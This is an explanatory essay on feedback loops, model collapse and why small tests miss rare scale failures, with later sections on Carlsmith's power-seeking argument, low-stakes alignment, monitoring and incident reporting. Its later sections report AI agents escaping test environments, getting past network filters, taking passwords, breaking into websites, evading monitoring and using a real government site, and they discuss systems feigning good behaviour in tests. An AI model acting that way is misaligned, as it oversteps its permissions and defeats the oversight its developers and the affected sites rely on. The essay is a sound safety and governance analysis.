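A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a video service predicts that someone will like a film and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, it can attract enough drivers to congest the road, making the prediction wrong. Perdomo and colleagues introduced this effect into machine learning theory in 2020 as performative prediction, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the results in *Performative Prediction*.

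Suppose a bank predicts what share of a group of borrowers will default and charges more interest when the share is higher. Higher interest causes more defaults. If the bank predicts a rate $\hat{y}$, the actual rate is

$$y = 5\% + 0.5\,\hat{y}.$$

A model trained on data from before this policy predicts 5%, and 7.5% of the borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10%, as in the feedback formula with $e = 5\%$ and $g = 0.5$. At 10% the forecast is accurate, but half of the defaults happen only because the bank made that forecast.

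Such a model is performatively stable, which means that no other model would do better on the data its use produces. The bank therefore has no reason, based on that data, to change the model, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be forecast accurately, regardless of how the forecasts affect the data, but that accurate forecasts are often undesirable.

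Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining settles down. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ how sensitive the training is to a change in the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from its best setting. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1,$$

and each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least this factor, which plays the part of $g$. The proof requires the error to form a single bowl around one best setting, which large neural networks don't satisfy. For them the theorem is a guide to what matters and can't guarantee that retraining settles.

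The theory also shows what a test before release leaves out. Let $\phi$ be the model in use, $\theta$ the new one, and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that result from using each. The error of the new model once it is in use is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

A developer can measure the first term on existing data. The term in brackets is the new model's effect on the data, which appears only when people use the model.

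Retraining can make a model underestimate a risk that its predecessor's warnings helped reduce. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain symptom will deteriorate without treatment. A hospital's model warns the staff about them, the staff treat them, and only 10% deteriorate. A new model trained on these records learns that the symptom is fairly harmless and gives no warning, so these patients go untreated and 40% deteriorate again. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this performative bias and recommends comparing outcomes under the new and previous models.

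How common such effects are depends on who acts on the forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property company whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, goes too far in claiming that the effect occurs whenever a prediction concerns people.

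### Training on text that earlier models wrote

The slowest loop runs through the web, where later models learn from text that earlier models produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when this text replaces human writing. They trained a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a data set of the same size. They then trained a second model on that data set and repeated the process for nine generations.

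"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on text generated by the one before. The study measured each model's perplexity on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Training on real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, but training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval churches, the first model continued writing about churches, while the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The paper calls this degradation model collapse.

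When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose each model learns perfectly from 10,000 texts written by the previous one, and a certain fact appears in one text in 10,000. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't contain the fact, and once it is missing, no later model can learn it. After nine generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 83%, while the frequency of common facts would hardly have changed. Real models also learn imperfectly, which makes the loss worse.

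In the experiment, each model generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which leaves out unusual ones and may have sped up the collapse. When the researchers added a random 10% of the original articles to every generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. If each generation adds bias $e$ and a share $r$ of its training data is always real, roughly $1-r$ of the existing bias carries over, so the total tends to $e/r$ instead of growing without limit.

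In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, errors increased with every generation. When they added the output to the original stories and all the earlier output, errors stayed the same or fell. The larger training set explains only part of the difference, because errors also rose when the researchers replaced the old data with ever more generated text.

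They explain these results with a simple linear model. If generated data replace the real data, each generation adds an equal amount of error, as when $g = 1$. If data accumulate, the $i$-th generation adds only about $1/i^2$ as much, because its output makes up a smaller share of the whole. The table gives the approximate total, with the first model's error as 1:

| What the next model learns from | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
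|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 10 | 100 |
| Only the last model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The real data and all earlier output | 1.55 | 1.63 |

With accumulated data, the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. This is good evidence that keeping real data prevents complete collapse. However, errors still rose slowly in models that generate pictures of faces, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating a lot of generated data produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

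Average error can also stay low while one mistake becomes permanent. If three human-written pages give a composer's correct birth year and a hundred generated pages give the wrong one, keeping the three pages in the training data won't help much. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding new real data in every training round, but developers then need a way to tell new human writing from generated text.

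### Which loops testers can rehearse

Whether testers can rehearse a loop depends mainly on how long a round takes and who takes part in it:

| Loop | Length of a round | What testers can do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Within a task | Seconds to hours | Run every round and score the result with a measure the agent can't see |
| Conversation | Minutes to months | Run long conversations with simulated users, who may not change their minds as real people do |
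| Training on ratings | Weeks or months | Train several versions in a row on a small group's ratings |
| Forecasts | Days to years | Measure accuracy on past data, but not how people will respond |
| Text on the web | Months to years | Repeat the loop with small models, without knowing how much future text will be generated |

Only the first loop can run in full without real users. OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health cover part of the second, but a model generates the simulated users' reactions. Developers have to learn about the others from real use, and a small trial exposes fewer people than a full release.

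### What a trial with a control group shows

In a trial, some people use the new system while a control group keeps the old one. The difference between the groups is $e$ after one round and $e(1+g)$ after two. Dividing the second difference by the first and subtracting 1 gives $g$. An A/B test that stops after one round, before any feedback has occurred, gives only $e$.

Estimating $g$ from two rounds takes a very large trial. Suppose 10% of what people watch is crime drama, $e$ is one percentage point, $g$ is 0.9, and the service records one choice per person in each round. To estimate $g$ to within 0.1, the service needs about 3.3 million people in each group. Even then, $g$ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so the final bias could be as low as 5 points or could grow without limit.

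A longer trial is more useful than a larger one. After ten rounds the bias would be 6.5 points, and about 7,000 people in each group would be enough to measure it to within roughly one point. The service would observe the accumulated bias directly rather than calculating it from $g$. At the pace of *CharacterFlywheel* (15 rounds in nine months), however, ten rounds would take six months.

A trial can also miss a loop that passes through something both groups share. If the service trains its next model on everyone's viewing, a trial group with 1% of the users supplies only 1% of the data. A loop with $g = 0.9$ then returns less than 1% of the bias, and returns it to both groups, so the difference between them stays at $e$. The service can avoid this by training a separate model for the trial group on only that group's data.

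A developer can't separate the data when the feedback loop involves roads or house prices, because people in the control group drive on the same roads and buy in the same market. The developer has to compare whole towns instead, and 20 towns give only 20 observations, however many people live in them. In a hospital, the control group would be patients whose doctors see no warnings. Doctors may refuse to withhold a warning that could save someone, but a hospital that introduces the system one ward at a time can use the wards still waiting for it as the control group.

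Developers have no copy of today's web without chatbot text to use as a control. The closest substitute is text collected before chatbots became common, on which a developer can train a comparison model. That model will lack everything people have written since, so a difference between it and a model trained on recent web text could come from generated text or from newer information.

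## How unseen scale failures affect the decision to deploy

A developer that can't rehearse a feedback loop, or whose tests were too small to contain a rare failure, still has to decide whether to release its system. A four-step argument suggests that some of these decisions will be wrong:

1. Developers decide largely on evidence from small tests.
2. Failures that depend on volume, identical copies, contact between agents or effects on the surroundings are under-represented in that evidence.
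3. The benefits of the system are visible at once.
4. So a system with serious scale failures can look worth deploying.

Suppose a new model would answer a billion queries a day, each worth one cent to the user, and would fail once in ten million queries. Each day it would bring $10 million of benefit and fail about 100 times. If each failure costs $1,000 to put right, the failures cost $100,000 a day, and the developer should release the model. If each failure does $1 million of harm, they cost $100 million a day, ten times the benefit. A test of 10,000 queries would show no failures 99.9% of the time in either case, so the developer would probably see the same result in both.

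As with aircraft software, fixing the failures that tests reveal leaves mostly the rare ones.

### Carlsmith's third premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) includes a similar step in its six-premise argument about advanced AI. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans. The third premise is that developers will find it much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that do so on some inputs but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy".

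A system is attractive to deploy if it behaves well on the inputs that people see before they decide, but to be safe it has to behave well on every input. A service with a billion queries a day receives a trillion in under three years. Scale failures widen the gap between these two standards because they are the failures that the inputs seen before deployment are least likely to trigger.

Carlsmith separates power-seeking that begins during testing from power-seeking that begins after deployment. He would prefer that it happen during testing, when the developer has more control. But a system that behaved well in testing may meet new inputs and opportunities after deployment. A system can also break out of a test and gain influence that nobody decided to give it, which he calls unintentional deployment. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this description. No release decision preceded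 it, so an argument about release decisions doesn't cover it.

In his account, the decision to deploy depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they count. People may release a system they know to be flawed if they expect it to misbehave "only on rare inputs". At a billion queries a day, an input that occurs once in ten million queries arrives about every 15 minutes.

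Four further factors make a bad decision more likely. The first is competition, which can push a careful developer to release early, and the developer keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk. The second is the number of developers. If ten of them independently assess equally dangerous systems, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system is about 65%. The third is usefulness. A system that could design a vaccine during a pandemic would be hard to leave unused, even if people suspected it was unsafe. The fourth is deception. A capable system whose aims conflict with its developer's might behave well in tests in order to be released, and it could do so however many tests the developer ran, so even testing at deployment scale might not expose it.

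### What the argument doesn't show

Most scale failures don't involve seeking power. A chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose once in ten million replies, and pricing agents can charge too much, without any plan. Someone could accept all four steps of the argument about scale but reject Carlsmith's premise, which also requires capable systems with problematic aims.

To show that scale failures are catastrophic, Carlsmith's argument needs three premises beyond the use of a flawed system: that such systems seek power with very large effects, that people fail to stop them, and that the result is permanent and terrible. When he published the report, he put the chance that all six premises would come true by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

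A failure that is both hidden and catastrophic has to meet two conditions that are hard to satisfy together. Hadshar (2023) points out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that a system's wrong goals would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy it in high-stakes settings, yet diverge extremely from the intended goals once it was there. She found no catastrophic case and no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' intentions, and she called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Her finding of no public example is now out of date, because many of the July agents sought equipment and passwords that they had no right to use. However, they did so to perform well on a test, and the harm was far from catastrophic.

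### What a release to 1% of users can find

Few developers now rely on a small test alone. They can forecast rare failures or replay old conversations, and they can release a new model to 1% of users first. A staged release seems to answer the argument directly, because real users supply both the queries and the volume. The table shows how likely at least one failure is in a service with a billion queries a day:

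| Stage | Queries | Failure rate of 1 in 10 million | Failure rate of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for a day | 10 million | 63% | 1% |
| 1% of users for a week | 70 million | 99.9% | 6.8% |
| 10% of users for a day | 100 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| All users for a day | 1 billion | practically 100% | 63% |

The largest services handle so many queries that a week of release to 1% of users will almost certainly produce a failure that occurs once in ten million queries. Smaller services need longer. At a service that receives ten million queries a day, the same failure would occur about once a day at full release, but a 1% stage would take 100 days on average to produce one.

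The rule of three gives a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the service. If a stage with a share $f$ of the traffic runs for $d$ days without a failure, the developer can't rule out

$$\frac{3}{f\,d}$$

failures a day at full release. After a clean week at 1%, that is 43 a day. This is acceptable for wrong train times, but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

Someone also has to notice the failures. Suppose one victim in 100 complains. The chance of at least one complaint is then 7% after a week at the 1% stage, which produces about seven failures, and 63% after the first day at full release, which produces 100. An automated grader may not help much at the 1% stage, because its false alarms could far outnumber the one real failure a day.

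Staged release is less effective at revealing failures that spread between agents. Suppose each agent exchanges messages with 200 others, and a copy of the new model has a 5% chance of accepting a false statement from another copy, while older models never accept it. If only 1% of agents run the new model, each has two contacts running it, so it passes the error to 0.1 others on average and the error dies out. At full release it passes the error to ten. The error starts to spread only when more than 10% of agents run the new model, so a developer that moved from 1% to 5% to 25% would see nothing unusual until the last step. The developer could learn more from the same number of agents by giving the new model to every agent in a few companies whose agents mostly exchange messages within the company.

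Deploying identical copies of a model raises a similar difficulty. If one bank in ten tries a new loan model, the people it wrongly rejects can still borrow elsewhere. They are shut out of every bank only once the others adopt it.

Small tests may reveal more than a simple count suggests, because a model that often makes minor mistakes probably makes serious ones too. OpenAI's researchers found some support for this when their ranking of models by faults in ordinary chats almost matched the ranking from a tool designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. But a developer can only learn from such a ranking which model is safer, not whether it fails once in a million queries or once in a billion. The ranking also contains no information about failures that come from the way agents are connected.

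### Loud failures and slow repairs

The costs of a bad system also become visible, sometimes quickly. Carlsmith expects that if developers couldn't stop house-cleaning robots from killing people's cats, there would be a shortage of profitable robots rather than many dead cats. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith also notes that drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

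These pressures are strongest against common failures, which many people notice and complain about. Even then, every copy keeps making the mistake until the developer fixes it. At a billion queries a day, a failure that affects one reply in 1,000 produces about 42,000 bad replies an hour. OpenAI needed about four days to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, although the fault was obvious by the third day.

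Rare failures attract less attention, and the people who see them may misjudge them. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through its network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. OpenAI later acknowledged that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

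A quick repair can also hide the problem. In Carlsmith's example, a developer penalises a system for lying, which teaches it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. He gives two more reasons why early warnings may not always be enough. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer without the systems becoming safer. And some developers will go ahead despite the warnings, much as countries kept burning fossil fuels decades after scientists agreed about climate change.

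### Low-stakes and high-stakes failures

Most harms can be undone, which is the best objection to the whole argument. A company can refund a wrong charge, restore a deleted file from a backup or correct a birth year. If tests before release can't find these failures, a developer can reasonably release the system, watch for them and fix them. Almost every technology has improved this way, and a rule against releasing anything with undiscovered failures would have stopped aircraft and medicines too.

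In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes when this approach works. He calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or handful of decisions matters much. What matters is only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly when its inputs change, but retraining on those inputs corrects it before anything irreversible happens, so developers don't have to anticipate every difficult input.

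He gives a formal version for an AI that makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the outcome, provided that the AI behaves well afterwards. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The goal is a total loss, compared with an AI that always behaves well, of at most the order of

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}.$$

If $T$ grows 100-fold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on loss per decision falls to a tenth. Like the theorem on repeated retraining, this guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, and Christiano argues only that they will probably behave similarly.

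The product $\rho k$ is the total damage the AI can do before retraining, and the limit is meaningful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a service makes a billion decisions a day and retraining takes a week, so $k$ is seven billion. If the worst decision costs one cent, the damage before retraining is at most $70 million. But if one answer in ten billion could help someone cause a trillion-dollar disaster, $\rho$ is a trillion dollars, and the limit guarantees nothing. This is true however rare the dangerous answer is, because $\rho$ measures the worst decision rather than the average.

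Scale also lengthens the delay, because $k$ counts decisions and a service with ten times as many copies makes ten times as many decisions during the same week of retraining. A fault that all the copies share can then do great damage even if each decision matters little, as when thousands of copies make the same wrong payment before anyone stops them.

Correcting failures after they happen is suitable only when the stakes are low, because a correction can prevent the next failure but cannot undo the last one. Carlsmith contrasts a bridge collapse with the escape of an engineered virus. The collapse does limited damage and engineers learn from it, but the virus spreads and becomes harder to contain. A laboratory that stores such a virus therefore needs precautions that would be absurd for a bridge, such as protection against a nuclear attack. He thinks a capable AI system able to copy itself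 would resemble the virus. A developer that notices a system opening a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has already copied itself to unknown computers may be very hard to remove.

The two kinds of failure aren't always easy to tell apart in advance. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, a situation can become very dangerous by deteriorating in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Feedback loops could cause this kind of decline, and retraining wouldn't correct it if the people judging the system's outputs couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

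### Monitoring and stopping a system in use

Developers have begun to monitor their systems closely, at least inside their own companies. OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its staff's work with coding agents and sends the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor examined tens of millions of pieces of work in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. None reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

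If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the rule of three puts the rate of the most serious behaviour below one in ten million, provided the monitor would have caught every case. The main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a recent OpenAI model that might share blind spots with the agents it watches, although OpenAI also uses older models. The bound also applies only to staff coding work, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. The monitor checks an agent's actions after the agent takes them, so for now it can limit a high-stakes failure but can't prevent one. OpenAI hopes a faster monitor could eventually check actions beforehand.

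A company can also detect a problem and still fail to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic kill switch failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A company can rehearse a shutdown much more easily than it can test for a one-in-a-billion failure.

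Restoring an earlier version is the usual remedy for a faulty release. This works only while the developer still controls the system, and a company can't recall model weights it has published.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources described models bypassing safeguards, escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. The cases came from internal tests and real use, and included failed attempts. Most were not known to have caused harm.

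Some of the tests were deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, so the total doesn't show how often models misbehave in ordinary work. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment where the task couldn't be solved any other way. Mills also notes that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate produces many incidents.

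Without the number of runs, the count doesn't show whether these were scale failures. If 20,000 incidents came from 500,000 runs, the rate was 4%, and a test of 100 runs would have revealed the problem 98% of the time. If they came from 50 million runs, the rate was one in 2,500, and the same test would have missed it 96% of the time. To learn from the incidents, outsiders would need the rate for each kind of behaviour and the setting in which it occurred.

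### What developers have to report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that, for now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the practice page failed to load and the model used the real State Department website instead. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Afterwards, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for doing so. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

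Binding rules exist in some places, with different deadlines. The table draws on Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026):

| Place | Status | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
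| European Union | Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, update every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Report critical incidents, with deadlines that depend on severity |
| New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Begins in 2028 | Yearly independent audits |
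| Australia | Proposed in November 2026 | Notify the government "rapidly", with thresholds still to be decided |

Australia's proposal came after OpenAI agents broke into a government health website. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the affected agency. A deadline can shorten such delays only if the law covers the incident, and the July attack shows that coverage can be uncertain. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials judged that the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the EU's law required this report but may not require one for future incidents.

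GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover training, testing and internal use, as well as near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't). It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a way to share the lessons with other developers. Reports of near misses are especially useful for rare failures. If one in 1,000 occurrences of a failure causes serious harm, a regulator who receives reports only of harm will get one report per 1,000 occurrences, and the first may arrive after a disaster.

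Sharing reports, like running a larger test, makes rare failures easier to recognise. If ten companies each see the same failure twice a year, each may dismiss it as an oddity, while someone with all 20 reports could recognise a pattern. The companies would first have to agree on what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025.
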